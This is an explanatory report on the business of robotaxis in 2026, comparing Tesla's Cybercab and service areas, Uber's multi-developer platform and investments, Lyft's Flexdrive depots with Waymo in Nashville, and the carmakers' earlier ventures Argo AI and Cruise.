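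*Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla had 34 cars for the whole Houston area in October. Waymo had about 50 there in September. Neither fleet was large enough to offer Houston much of a taxi service. Tesla had also drawn its new Houston boundary in the shape of a rocket, so the size of an operating area on its map is partly a joke and partly marketing.

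Austin has Tesla's largest Robotaxi service area. Tesla extended it in early December from 443 to 689 square miles, reaching the northern suburb of Round Rock, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). Waymo covered about 150 square miles of the city in September. But enthusiasts found that Tesla's app did not accept bookings everywhere inside the new boundary.

The roads a car may use matter as much as the boundary of its operating area. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* that a September ride to the Domain, a shopping district in north Austin, took 70 minutes instead of ten because Tesla's robotaxis could not use highways. A large operating area is much less useful without highways, since the longest trips need them most. Waymo's riders have had the same problem since November, when the company paused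 its freeway service.

### The Cybercab

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel, joined the Austin fleet on September 3, 2026. Its driving software uses images from eight exterior cameras. Like other Teslas, it has no lidar, which saves money, but engineers still disagree about whether leaving it out is safe. The trunk holds two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags.

Tesla built the first Cybercab at its Texas factory in February and gave employees rides on the factory site in July. The launch was a small event that Musk did not attend. The car went into service in Dallas in November, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on December 10. In other cities, riders still get a Model Y.

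The regulator auditing the car's safety certification asked Tesla for answers on 21 points and extended the deadline by 30 days to October 30.

The Cybercab departs from Tesla's original plan, in which customers paid for the cars that were supposed to become taxis. So far, Tesla has built Cybercabs for itself and at its own expense. Its factory has the capacity to make more than 125,000 a year, and Musk has talked about having two million in the United States. If Tesla owned a fleet that size, it would have far more taxis than Waymo and face the same kind of financial risk if too few people rode in them.

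On October 21, 2026, Tesla told investors that it would also sell the Cybercab to customers. Lars Moravy, its vice-president of vehicle engineering, said the company was trying to deliver the first ones by the end of the year. Musk added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs. Dow asked what a buyer would do with a car that had no steering wheel and, at that point, no software licensed for private use.

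In mid-November, Tesla emailed selected customers invitations to order a Cybercab for personal use (Moon 2026, *Tesla starts taking Cybercab orders for personal use*). At $29,990, it is Tesla's cheapest car (Cabral 2026, *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*). Buyers must put down a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription". Deliveries begin in Austin in December. The car works only where Tesla already runs its taxi service, in parts of Texas and Florida (Potter, *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990*).

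The car and the subscription come to about $47,600 over five years, with the first month free, before tax, electricity and insurance. Tesla decides where the car may go, so an owner in Austin could ride to work in it but could not take it to Houston. If the owner stops paying for the subscription, nobody can drive the car. The email to buyers states, "Subscription required for operation." This is still the nearest thing to a driverless car that an American consumer can order.

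### Lending your car to the network

Musk described the customer-owned ride network in a plan he published in July 2016. Owners would tap a button in Tesla's app to add their cars to a shared fleet and earn money from them. Tesla would run its own cars only in cities where customers did not supply enough.

Ten years later, Tesla supplies all the taxis, and customers cannot add their own cars. An obvious reason is that Tesla can inspect, clean and update its own cars, and take them off the road quickly if something goes wrong. This is harder to do with customers' cars. Tesla also does not want to offer rides through other companies' apps for now. In July 2026 it said it expected far more demand than it could supply, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

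The bigger problem for the original idea is geography. Its appeal was that one update would make cars driverless everywhere at once, but Musk now describes a gradual rollout. He said in April 2026 that Tesla would release unsupervised driving to customers as it confirmed that each area was safe, because a city may have a confusing junction, bad road markings or difficult weather. Tesla also lists testing, permits and training for local emergency crews among the steps before it opens its taxi service in a new metro area.

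That approach is sensible and looks a lot like Waymo's. Tesla could still grow faster, because the cars would already be there when it opened a city. But it would still have to do the work of opening each city, and until it does, a customer in Ohio, for example, has a supervised car no matter what the software can do in Austin.

### Owners of older cars

Some customers' cars will need new parts to become driverless. Musk said in April 2026 that Hardware 3, the computer Tesla fitted from 2019 until it began switching to Hardware 4 in 2023, "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. Several million of the cars Tesla has sold have Hardware 3 or an older computer. Many of their owners bought FSD when Tesla was telling them the car already had everything it needed.

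Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can fetch data from memory. The driving software is a large neural network, and the computer has to read the network's values from memory repeatedly as the car moves. Hardware 3 does this at one-eighth the speed of Hardware 4, so it must run a much smaller network or react more slowly. Neither is acceptable in a car with nobody watching.

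Tesla has offered these owners "v14 lite", a smaller version of its current software trained to copy the behaviour of the full one. American owners began to receive it around the middle of 2026. It improves the car, but a human must still supervise the driving. Musk also offered people who had bought FSD a discount if they traded in their car for one with Hardware 4. He said Tesla would replace the computer and cameras in existing cars too, and would set up small factories in big cities to do it because service centres would be too slow.

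This would be a fair remedy if it happened, and Tesla has a precedent for it, having given Hardware 3 to earlier FSD buyers for free. But Musk gave no date or price for the new upgrade. Before the October 2026 earnings call, shareholders voted on which questions Tesla should answer, and the fifth-ranked question asked when owners would learn whether the upgrade was free. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla skipped that question and answered others that ranked below it. Tesla may have done so because of the cost. New computers and cameras for even one million cars, at a hypothetical $1,000 per car, would cost more than Tesla's net profit for the third quarter.

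Musk said that converting the older cars would also let them join the ride network. Each car that Tesla does not upgrade therefore leaves the network with one fewer taxi, even though a customer has already paid for the car.

### Tesla's reply on missed dates

Tesla mainly defends its delays on safety grounds. Musk said in April that the limiting factor was "rigorous validation" and that he did not want a single injury as the service grew. In July the company again named reliability as the key to expansion. This is a good reason for being late, because a company that removed its monitors on a date chosen a year earlier, regardless of how the cars performed, would deserve much harsher criticism than Tesla gets.

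If validation determines when Tesla can remove the safety monitor, nobody can know the month in advance, and after ten years Tesla should know not to announce one. Its business still gives it a reason to make forecasts. Waymo riders pay for a trip today, so a promise about next year is worth little to them. Tesla buyers pay now for a car that may be worth more if it can eventually drive itself, and shareholders likewise pay for shares that may rise if that happens. Musk may well believe every date he gives, but optimistic ones also help Tesla sell cars.

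Tesla's results in 2026 are a better defence of this approach. The company drove its first million unsupervised miles over about eight months, and by December it was covering more than that every week, if its latest figures exclude supervised driving. Its camera-only cars now carry the public with an empty driver's seat, which some people said in 2024 would never happen. But Tesla drove those miles in its own taxis, inside areas that it had opened one by one. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, now says unsupervised driving will reach the cars that customers already own "somewhere around Q2 next year", with version 15 of the software.

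## Uber: put many developers' cars on one app

Waymo and Tesla each build their own driving system, and Uber used to do the same. In *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, Singh (2026) recalls that in the mid-2010s Uber thought it needed its own system to survive once cars no longer needed drivers. A rival with driverless cars would not have to pay drivers, so it could charge less than Uber for the same trip.

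Uber's self-driving programme went badly. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a state permit, and California revoked their registrations a week later. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets, and Uber settled in February 2018 by giving Waymo shares in Uber. The next month an Uber test car, whose safety monitor had been looking at a phone, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle.

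*Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash* (Carscoops) and *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) both trace Uber's retreat to that death. Money probably also mattered, since the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and the pandemic had cut demand for rides. In December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received about a quarter of its shares.

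### Why Uber wants a mixed network

Uber now bases its argument on how much demand for rides varies by the hour. Suppose a city needs 1,000 cars at six o'clock on a Friday evening and 200 at four o'clock on a Tuesday morning. A company that runs only robotaxis could buy 1,000, but 800 of them would sit idle overnight. It could buy 300 and keep them busy, but on Friday most of its customers would have to wait or open another app.

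On Uber, the 300 robotaxis could work through the quiet hours, and human drivers, who pay for their own cars and choose their own hours, could join them at busy times. Uber's then finance chief made this case at an investor conference in December 2025, saying that riders need a mixed network to avoid long waits, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)* (2025).

Human drivers also cover trips that a robotaxi cannot make. If a rider wants to go beyond the operating area, or a storm has stopped the driverless cars, Uber can send a human driver. When Waymo paused its Bay Area service in November, customers using Waymo's own app had to find another ride.

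Uber has some evidence that this keeps cars busy. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that robotaxis on the app often make between the mid-20s and low 30s of trips a day. Waymo's cars average roughly 20 across its whole fleet, based on the November estimates. But Khosrowshahi did not say which cities he meant, and Waymo's fleet includes cars still being tested in places with no riders, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

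The flexibility in this argument comes from the human drivers, though, so Uber would have it with just one robotaxi partner. Adding a second or third brand does little to help with the Friday rush, because demand for every brand peaks at the same time. Working with several developers protects Uber if one of them fails or leaves, and gives it a better bargaining position with the rest.

So Uber also needs several developers to succeed. Khosrowshahi thinks they will. He compares them to the makers of large AI models, several of which ended up with good models although many people expected one to win. So far, Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and Hyundai-owned Motional all give driverless rides to the American public, but Waymo has most of the cars and Tesla is keeping its own off other companies' apps.

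Uber has time to wait for the others to catch up. In August, Khosrowshahi put weekly robotaxi trips in the hundreds of thousands, compared with about 300 million weekly trips on Uber, including deliveries. The 20 largest American cities, where robotaxis are arriving first, account for only 30% of Uber's US bookings and 25% of its US profits.

### What Uber offers a developer

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to list its cars on Uber's app. Zoox did this in Las Vegas on November 16, 2026, the first time it had offered rides through another company. Uber riders cannot request a Zoox specifically, but the app may send one when they order an ordinary service such as UberX or Wait & Save. Turning on autonomous rides in the app's settings improves the odds, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси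 Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026) reports that the setting does not guarantee a driverless car and that the ride costs nothing extra.

Zoox gains Uber's customers while keeping its own app and customers. Uber also brings business relationships that a small robotaxi company would struggle to build. Uber and Zoox signed a deal with MGM Resorts to set up pickup points and signs at MGM's Las Vegas properties, where tourists could otherwise spend a long time looking for the right entrance.

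Motional followed in Las Vegas at the start of December with its first commercial driverless service. Focal News' *Motional, Uber launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Motional's rides also cost no more than ordinary ones. Las Vegas is now the closest U.S. example of the marketplace Uber describes, since the app can send a human driver or a driverless car from either of two rival developers.

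Uber buys shares in other developers it partners with, partly to reserve a supply of their cars, and ties the payments to milestones. Its finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, says this puts Uber "front of the line" when the cars are ready. Uber's backing also makes it easier for developers to attract other investors. Krishnamurthy says that for every dollar Uber has invested, its partners have raised another $2.50 elsewhere.

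Carmakers need some assurance of sales before they build a robotaxi version of a car, and Uber gives them orders. It has promised to put about 120,000 vehicles on the road over the next few years. One of the largest deals is with the electric carmaker Rivian. Uber may invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian by 2031, and the fleet could reach 50,000 cars, starting with 10,000 from 2028. Rivian is building the cars and developing its own driving software for them.

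Uber also helps partners with property and fleet operations, and it collects training data. A new unit, AV Labs, is sending out hundreds of cars with robotaxi-grade sensors to record the situations that ride-hailing cars meet. Newer driving systems learn mostly from large numbers of examples, while older ones relied on hand-written rules, and rare situations are the hardest to collect. Uber wants to record them once and share them with every partner. This should help small developers most, though a recording is less useful to a company whose sensors differ from the ones that made it. Khosrowshahi says the cars record everything partners need and more, which would solve part of that problem.

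### Nuro, Lucid and Uber

The deal with Nuro and Lucid combines all of these arrangements. Two former Google engineers founded Nuro in 2016 to make small vehicles that delivered groceries and carried no people. Lucid makes expensive electric cars. In July 2025 the two companies agreed with Uber to build a robotaxi.

Lucid supplies the cars, starting with the Gravity, a three-row SUV. Nuro supplies the driving system, which runs on a computer from the chipmaker Nvidia. Uber or its fleet partners will own and run the cars, and riders will book them only through Uber. Nuro has much less to pay for than Waymo does under its arrangement, because Nuro does not have to buy a fleet or find riders.

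Uber originally agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid and put 20,000 Lucid vehicles on the road. In April 2026 it raised the investment to $500 million and the order to at least 35,000 vehicles, including a midsize model (Lucid, 2026). An affiliate of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund agreed to invest another $550 million. Including a $300 million share sale, the new money came to $1.05 billion, according to WardsAuto.

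Uber is investing in Nuro in stages. It joined a $203 million funding round in late 2025 that valued Nuro at $6 billion, and by June 2026 its total commitment was reportedly close to $500 million. Carscoops reports that the additional money depends on Nuro testing without a safety monitor, starting to carry passengers and expanding in 2027. These conditions protect Uber from paying the full amount if Nuro doesn't deliver, but they also give Nuro a financial reason to remove the monitor, which could conflict with safety.

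There is no obvious sign that Nuro rushed. From December 2025 it tested the Gravity around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston with a safety driver at the wheel. In May 2026 California gave it a permit to test the car without a driver, making it one of six companies allowed to run driverless tests in the state. Nuro also ran the car without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with vehicles that ignored the car's right of way (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*).

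On November 24, 2026, the companies announced that driverless tests had begun on public roads in the Silicon Valley cities of Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Employees will ride next, and the public launch should come in the first quarter of 2027.

The companies had originally planned to open in 2026, and on August 5 Khosrowshahi still listed the Bay Area among that year's launches. A delay of a few months is small for this industry, but the new date could slip too, because the partners still have to build the fleet, give rides to employees and get state permission to charge the public for driverless rides. Progress is also hard for outsiders to judge. AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) notes that the announcement doesn't give the number of cars, trips or miles in the tests.

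Lucid is another risk. In August, after bad press about the carmaker, an analyst asked Khosrowshahi whether it could deliver the order. He replied that Lucid's new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, was taking necessary steps to cut costs, and pointed to the support of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The fund has a stake in Lucid's survival, but it is also a large investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board. Uber is itself a Lucid shareholder as well as a customer. Its order is therefore weaker evidence that the car makes commercial sense than an order from an unconnected buyer would be.

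### Which partners carry riders without a driver

Uber has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners, including makers of delivery robots and drones. More than a dozen make robotaxis, and at least four of those carry the public on Uber with nobody in the driver's seat: Waymo, Zoox, Motional and the Chinese developer WeRide.

| Partner | Place | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Austin and Atlanta | Driverless rides |
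| WeRide | Abu Dhabi | Driverless rides since late 2025 |
| Zoox | Las Vegas | Driverless rides on Uber since November 2026 |
| Motional | Las Vegas | Driverless rides since December 2026 |
| WeRide | Riyadh | Launched in 2025 with safety monitors |
| Nuro and Lucid | San Francisco Bay Area | Driverless tests; public launch due in early 2027 |
| Zoox | Los Angeles | Rides on Uber due in 2027 |
| Wayve | London and Tokyo | In August, Uber planned to launch by the end of 2026 |
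| Baidu | London | In August, Uber planned to launch by the end of 2026 |
| Pony and Verne | Zagreb | In August, Uber planned to launch by the end of 2026 |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles and San Francisco | Due in 2027, with 28 cities worldwide by 2028 |
| Rivian | San Francisco and Miami | Possible in 2028 |

Uber offered driverless rides in the Gulf before most of its American partners did. WeRide's cars joined the app in Abu Dhabi in December 2024 with safety monitors on board and began running without them about a year later. In November 2025 Uber listed Riyadh among its launches and said Dubai, London and Munich would follow, according to TipRanks' *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*.

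Europe is further behind. Wayve, a British developer, received a UK permit only in late July 2026. Uber plans a service in Zagreb with the Chinese developer Pony and Verne, a local company.

WeRide, Baidu and Pony are much more useful to Uber abroad than at home, because American rules ban Chinese driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year. The platform approach lets Uber use a Chinese developer in Abu Dhabi, a British one in London and an American one in Austin, while its customers use the same app in all three cities.

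Khosrowshahi said in August that Uber was "live" in seven cities and on track for 15 by the end of the year, counting cities where a safety monitor still rides in the car. Losing the Bay Area launch makes 15 harder to reach. The target Uber set a year earlier, at least ten cities by the end of 2026, is more realistic.

In November he gave a more informative forecast, in cars. He said that about 700 fully autonomous vehicles should be on Uber by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Bloomberg estimated in September that Waymo had more than 500 cars in Austin and Atlanta combined. Khosrowshahi says Uber does not want to depend on one partner, but if the 700 includes those cars, Waymo would supply over 70% of Uber's driverless fleet, and all the other partners together would supply fewer than 200 cars.

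Even the 2027 forecast is less than half the number of cars Waymo already runs and under 2% of the 120,000 vehicles Uber has promised.

### How much Uber owns

Uber grew large without owning taxis because its drivers bring their own cars. A robotaxi has no driver, so someone else has to pay for the car. This weakens the common claim that Uber owns little, though how much depends on who buys the cars.

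Uber's move into robotaxis looks fairly cheap. The company says it will invest $10 billion in autonomous vehicles over several years, which is about as much spare cash as its business generated in the 12 months to June 2026 and less than half of what Waymo raised in 2026 alone.

But $10 billion would not cover the whole plan. Khosrowshahi expects the Lucid robotaxi to cost $70,000 to $80,000. If all 120,000 vehicles cost that much, they would total $8.4 billion to $9.6 billion, and the stakes in Nuro, Lucid and Rivian could cost another $2.25 billion. Some of the cars should be cheaper, Rivian's in particular, but the depots and chargers would add to the cost.

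If Lucid or Nuro failed, Uber could lose both its investment and the cars it was counting on. Uber lost $476 million before tax in the third quarter of 2026 when the value of its shareholdings fell, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). That loss covers all its holdings, many of which have nothing to do with self-driving, and Uber still made a net profit of $512 million.

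Uber's answer is to get others to own most of the fleet. Krishnamurthy told investors in August that Uber was working with outside financiers on ways to fund the vehicles, and that its own money was meant to get the business started. This could work well, as investors already buy aircraft and lease them to airlines. But if an airline fails, investors can lease its aircraft to another, whereas a Gravity full of Nuro's equipment is worth much less without Nuro's software and Uber's riders. Financiers may therefore ask Uber to guarantee them a minimum income from each car, which would leave Uber with much of the risk of ownership.

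## Lyft and the fleet operators: own, charge and clean other firms' robotaxis

Lyft cannot afford to copy Uber's investments. It generated $1.1 billion in spare cash in the 12 months to June 2026 (Lyft, 2026), roughly a tenth of Uber's figure. So while Uber buys shares in developers and orders thousands of cars, Lyft offers to look after cars that other companies own, as do several independent fleet operators.

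Ride-hailing drivers don't only drive their cars. They also wash them, fuel them and take them to the garage. The case for fleet operators is that somebody still has to do this work when a robotaxi has no driver. "They don't clean themselves," says John Parks, chief executive of Lyft's fleet subsidiary, Flexdrive, in Self Driving Cars 360's *Lyft is hiring ride-hailing drivers to service self-driving cars*.

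In theory, a fleet operator can also earn money whichever developer succeeds, because Baidu's cars need charging and cleaning just as Waymo's do.

### What a depot does

An electric robotaxi can work day and night, but it has to stop to charge. The depot that Flexdrive planned for Waymo's cars in Nashville has room for 42 charging stalls with dual-port chargers, Ross (2026) reports, so it could probably charge 84 cars at once. Flexdrive needed a power upgrade from the local utility before it could install all the chargers. Lyft says Flexdrive's software manages the charging to minimize the cars' time off the road.

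Workers clear out whatever riders have left behind and clean the sensors, since dirt on a camera can hide part of the road. They also inspect and repair the cars.

Sensor calibration is a more specialised job. The driving software needs the exact direction of each sensor. If a technician refits a lidar unit one degree off, an object 100 metres ahead will appear about 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, which is nearly half the width of a lane. After replacing a sensor, staff therefore check its readings against targets in known positions and correct the settings.

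The depot's operator doesn't always recover cars that break down or get stuck. In Austin and Atlanta, Waymo kept roadside assistance and left cleaning, charging, inspections and maintenance to Uber and its contractor, according to *Lyft and Waymo are partnering to bring robotaxis to Nashville*.

Flexdrive's Nashville depot is a 20-minute drive from downtown, so a car that goes there and back to charge spends 40 minutes driving without a fare. Lyft plans to add smaller charging and cleaning sites around the service area, as Parks explains in *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville* (2026).

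This work takes more people than remote assistance does. Flexdrive set out to hire more than 70 full-time staff in Nashville. If 70 people each work 40 hours a week, about 17 are on duty at any time. In a hypothetical fleet of 300 cars, that is one worker for every 18 cars. Waymo has one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars.

### How Lyft gave up its own driving system

Lyft once wanted to build its own driving system, as Uber did. In 2017 it started a unit called Level 5, named after the highest level of automation. In 2021 it sold the unit to Woven Planet, a Toyota subsidiary, for $550 million and said the sale would save it about $100 million a year.

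After that, Lyft relied on other companies' cars, and some of those companies stopped supplying them. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, put its cars on the Lyft app in Miami at the end of 2021 and shut down less than a year later. Motional's cars carried Lyft passengers in Las Vegas for years with a human at the wheel, but the company paused its rides in 2024. Motional now gives driverless rides in the city through Uber.

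Lyft bought Flexdrive in 2020 to rent cars to Lyft drivers who didn't have a suitable one. By 2026 Flexdrive managed roughly 15,000 vehicles from 24 sites in North America. It already knew how to keep thousands of heavily used cars clean and working, which was close to what Waymo needed.

Lyft also expects its human drivers to keep working alongside robotaxis. It says its rides in the part of San Francisco where robotaxis operate grew by about 20% in a year, the strongest growth in any of its markets that have them. Robotaxis have not wiped out Lyft's business there, but they may not have helped it either, because Lyft also credits an insurance reform for its growth across California.

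### Nashville

Waymo and Lyft announced their Nashville partnership in September 2025. Waymo said it chose Lyft for its "proven track record of fleet management" (Waymo, 2025). Waymo announced the first public rides in April, by invitation through its own app (Waymo, 2026). Flexdrive took over fleet operations in June. Lyft riders could get a Waymo from September 9, ahead of the end-of-year date Parks had hoped for.

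Waymo owns the cars, builds the driving system and deals with regulators, while Flexdrive cleans, charges, inspects and repairs the cars, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. Flexdrive does this for the whole Nashville fleet, including cars that riders book through Waymo.

The depot near the airport is a former Postal Service processing centre. Byrom gave its opening date as October 12, 2026. Lyft leases the building and would not tell Ross the rent or the cost of the renovation. City records list the electrical permits for the chargers at a value of $861,623, which gives some idea of the cost of preparing a site.

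Lyft may send a Waymo at no extra charge when a rider orders one of four ordinary ride types, such as Standard or Wait & Save. The rider unlocks the car with the Lyft app and can tap "Pull over" to end the trip early.

Riders who want a human driver can decline a Waymo or opt out completely, according to *Waymo Partners With Lyft Rideshare Service In Nashville* (Byrom, 2026). It is less clear whether riders who have never looked at the setting can be sent a Waymo. Lyft tells riders to select "Autonomous vehicles" in their ride settings and accept Waymo's terms, which suggests that everyone else gets a human driver, but Tamburin and Muller wrote that riders might get a Waymo automatically.

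The service on Lyft began in central Nashville. Waymo reached the city's airport in October (Akers, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxi Service Expands to BNA*), but in November Lyft was still planning to offer airport trips in Waymos.

### Who pays when a car stands idle

Lyft earns money in Nashville both from rides booked on its app and from fees for keeping the robotaxis available, according to *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* (Tessier, 2026).

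The fees are private, but a made-up example shows how they could divide the risk. Suppose Waymo pays Flexdrive $50 a day for each car that is clean, charged and ready to work. If few people want rides one week, Waymo loses fares but Flexdrive still gets its $50 a day per car. If Waymo moves 100 cars to another city, Flexdrive loses $5,000 a day and still has to pay the rent and most of its staff. Under a contract like this, the number of cars in the city matters more to Flexdrive than how many people ride in them.

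Lyft's executives still say they care most about utilisation, the share of a car's available time or miles spent carrying paying riders. Jeremy Bird, Lyft's executive vice-president of global growth, says the company will hold itself "most accountable" for keeping it high on either app, according to Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026). Utilisation matters to Lyft even though it doesn't own the cars, because Waymo is unlikely to send more of them to a city where they sit empty.

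In early November Lyft's finance chief said the Nashville fleet would grow significantly by the end of 2026. If it does, the cost of the new depot will be spread over more cars.

### Lyft's other partners

In November 2025, Lyft (2025) listed three places where Flexdrive would support new robotaxi services in 2026. So far, only Nashville has opened to the public as planned.

The second was Europe, where Lyft is working with Baidu. The two companies began testing in London in July 2026, along with Freenow, the European taxi app that Lyft bought in 2025, according to *Lyft and Baidu start testing robotaxis in London* (Dent, 2026). The cars use Baidu's sixth-generation system. Uber is ahead of Lyft in London, where it has opened a service with Wayve, though every car still has a safety monitor. Uber has also signed up Baidu for London.

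The third was Dallas. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, was to provide the driving system. Marubeni, a Japanese trading company, was to own the cars, and Flexdrive was to run the depots. In its remarks to investors in August 2026, Lyft discussed Nashville and London but not Dallas.

Lyft also has smaller projects, including rides in Atlanta with the developer May Mobility, which began in September 2025 with a safety monitor on board. It planned to add shuttles from the Austrian manufacturer Benteler in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Lyft Delivers Strong Bookings Outlook, Easing Concerns*. It also announced a plan with Tensor for self-driving cars that consumers would own and could make available for rides on the Lyft app, according to Lyft (2025). This resembles Tesla's plan for a network of customers' cars, except that Lyft would supply the riders.

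### Moove, Avis and Avomo

Waymo has hired several other companies to do the work that Flexdrive does in Nashville. Most of them were already in the business of looking after cars. Moove, for example, began in Nigeria by financing cars for ride-hailing drivers.

| Operator | City | Who brought it in | Work | Who owns the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexdrive | Nashville | Waymo | Charging, cleaning, inspections, repairs and the depot | Waymo |
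| Moove | Phoenix and Miami | Waymo | Fleet operations, depots and charging | Waymo |
| Avis | Dallas | Waymo | Fleet operations and depots | Waymo |
| Element | San Diego | Waymo | Depots, charging equipment and compliance | Waymo |
| Avomo | Austin and Atlanta | Uber | Cleaning, maintenance, inspections, charging and depots | Waymo |
| Marubeni, with Flexdrive | Dallas (planned) | Lyft and Mobileye | Marubeni to own the cars, Flexdrive to run the depots | Marubeni |

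The operators' names are easy to confuse. *Lyft and Waymo are partnering to bring robotaxis to Nashville* calls Uber's contractor in Austin and Atlanta "Moove Cars". That appears to be the Spanish group behind Avomo, not the Moove that works in Phoenix and Miami.

As the owner, Waymo bears the main loss from an idle car in all of these arrangements except the planned one with Marubeni. This appeals to a company like Avis, which bears that loss itself in its rental business but in Dallas can earn money from cars that Waymo paid for.

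The operators still take some risk, because they pay the same for a lease and a power connection however many cars they serve. How much of that cost the developer covers depends on the contracts, and the companies have not published the terms.

Another problem for Avomo is that its work depends on Waymo's relationship with Uber. Waymo has told Uber that it will launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, as soon as their contract allows. It could keep Avomo on, but it would be free to choose another company.

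### Waymo could do the work itself

This business is vulnerable because its biggest customer, Waymo, can already do the work itself. Waymo runs its own depots in some cities and hires operators in others, according to Insurance Journal's *Lyft, Waymo to Offer Driverless Rides in Nashville in 2026* (2025). Even in Nashville, Waymo had carried the public for about two months before Flexdrive took over.

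Waymo also benefits from using a different operator in almost every city. It can compare their costs and performance, and no single operator can halt the whole service. This makes it hard for any operator to raise its prices.

Fleet operators can get paid whichever driving system wins, but only if the winning company wants outside help. Tesla, which runs its own depots, doesn't. If Tesla took most of the American market, Flexdrive could have very few robotaxis to service, however good its depots were. Uber could also take some of the work, since it has been investing heavily in its own fleet infrastructure.

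Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, replies that companies such as Waymo and Tesla are unlikely to want to charge, clean and repair the cars themselves, according to TBPN Digest's *Lyft posts best earnings ever* (2025). The work is local and needs many employees, and a software company may prefer to spend its money and attention elsewhere. Waymo's choice of outside operators for several of its new cities supports Risher's view, but Tesla's approach doesn't.

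Parks makes a different argument, that Lyft is more efficient because it runs both the app and the depot. "We don't have third parties coming in to operate the site," Parks told Ross. But Lyft is a third party to Waymo, which also has an app and could use the same argument to justify taking over the depot.

The operators' buildings give them better protection against being replaced. A depot needs a lot of space and electricity close to where people want rides, and Parks says real estate in Nashville is hard to find. An operator with a good site, working chargers and trained staff would be slow and awkward to replace, especially if Waymo wanted to add hundreds of cars at the same time. This protection is strongest while Waymo is in a hurry to open cities, because once a city's fleet stops growing, Waymo will have more time to look for its own building.

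## Automakers: sell self-driving as a feature of the family car

A carmaker that sells a car to a family doesn't need a depot, because the family charges or fuels the car, cleans it, and pays for it even while it is parked. Most big carmakers would rather add automation to that business than run taxis.

Automakers point out that Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, mostly in private cars. Waymo's fleet was covering about six million miles a week in late November 2026, or roughly one in every 10,000 miles Americans drive. A robotaxi industry 100 times that size would still account for only about 1% of the driving.

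Highways are the easiest place to begin. Interstates make up about 1% of the length of American roads but carry about a quarter of the traffic. They have no traffic lights, pedestrian crossings or oncoming cars in the same lanes, so a system that works only there is much easier to build than one for city streets. A carmaker can sell it years earlier because the owner can drive the rest of the way, whereas a robotaxi has to handle the whole trip.

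Carmakers also think drivers will pay for the time self-driving frees up. Sterling Anderson, the chief product officer of General Motors (GM), promises a system that "actually gives you your time back", according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). The consulting firm PwC estimates that software services can earn margins of 30% to 40%, compared with about 10% for selling vehicles.

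Supervised driving doesn't free up drivers' time, because they still have to watch the road. The argument that self-driving frees up time therefore depends on eyes-off driving (Level 3), which lets drivers look away until the car alerts them to take over. Mercedes and BMW both sold eyes-off systems but dropped them in 2026. GM plans to launch one in 2028.

### Argo AI and Cruise

Ford and GM tried robotaxis first. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. The next year it committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up that former Google and Uber engineers had just founded in Pittsburgh. Volkswagen invested in Argo in 2020, contributing cash and its Audi self-driving unit in a deal worth $2.6 billion.

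Argo ran cars with nobody at the wheel in Miami and Austin, but only for its own employees. It closed because of money rather than a crash. In 2022 it couldn't attract new investors, and its two owners didn't want to pay for the remaining years of work themselves, so they shut it down that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable driverless cars were a long way off and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford moved hundreds of Argo's engineers to its supervised driving system, BlueCruise.

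GM's Cruise came closer to being a business. GM bought the San Francisco start-up in 2016 and planned to open a taxi service in 2019. Cruise missed that date but began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise didn't clearly tell regulators about the dragging. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks later, and the company eventually admitted to filing a false report with the federal government.

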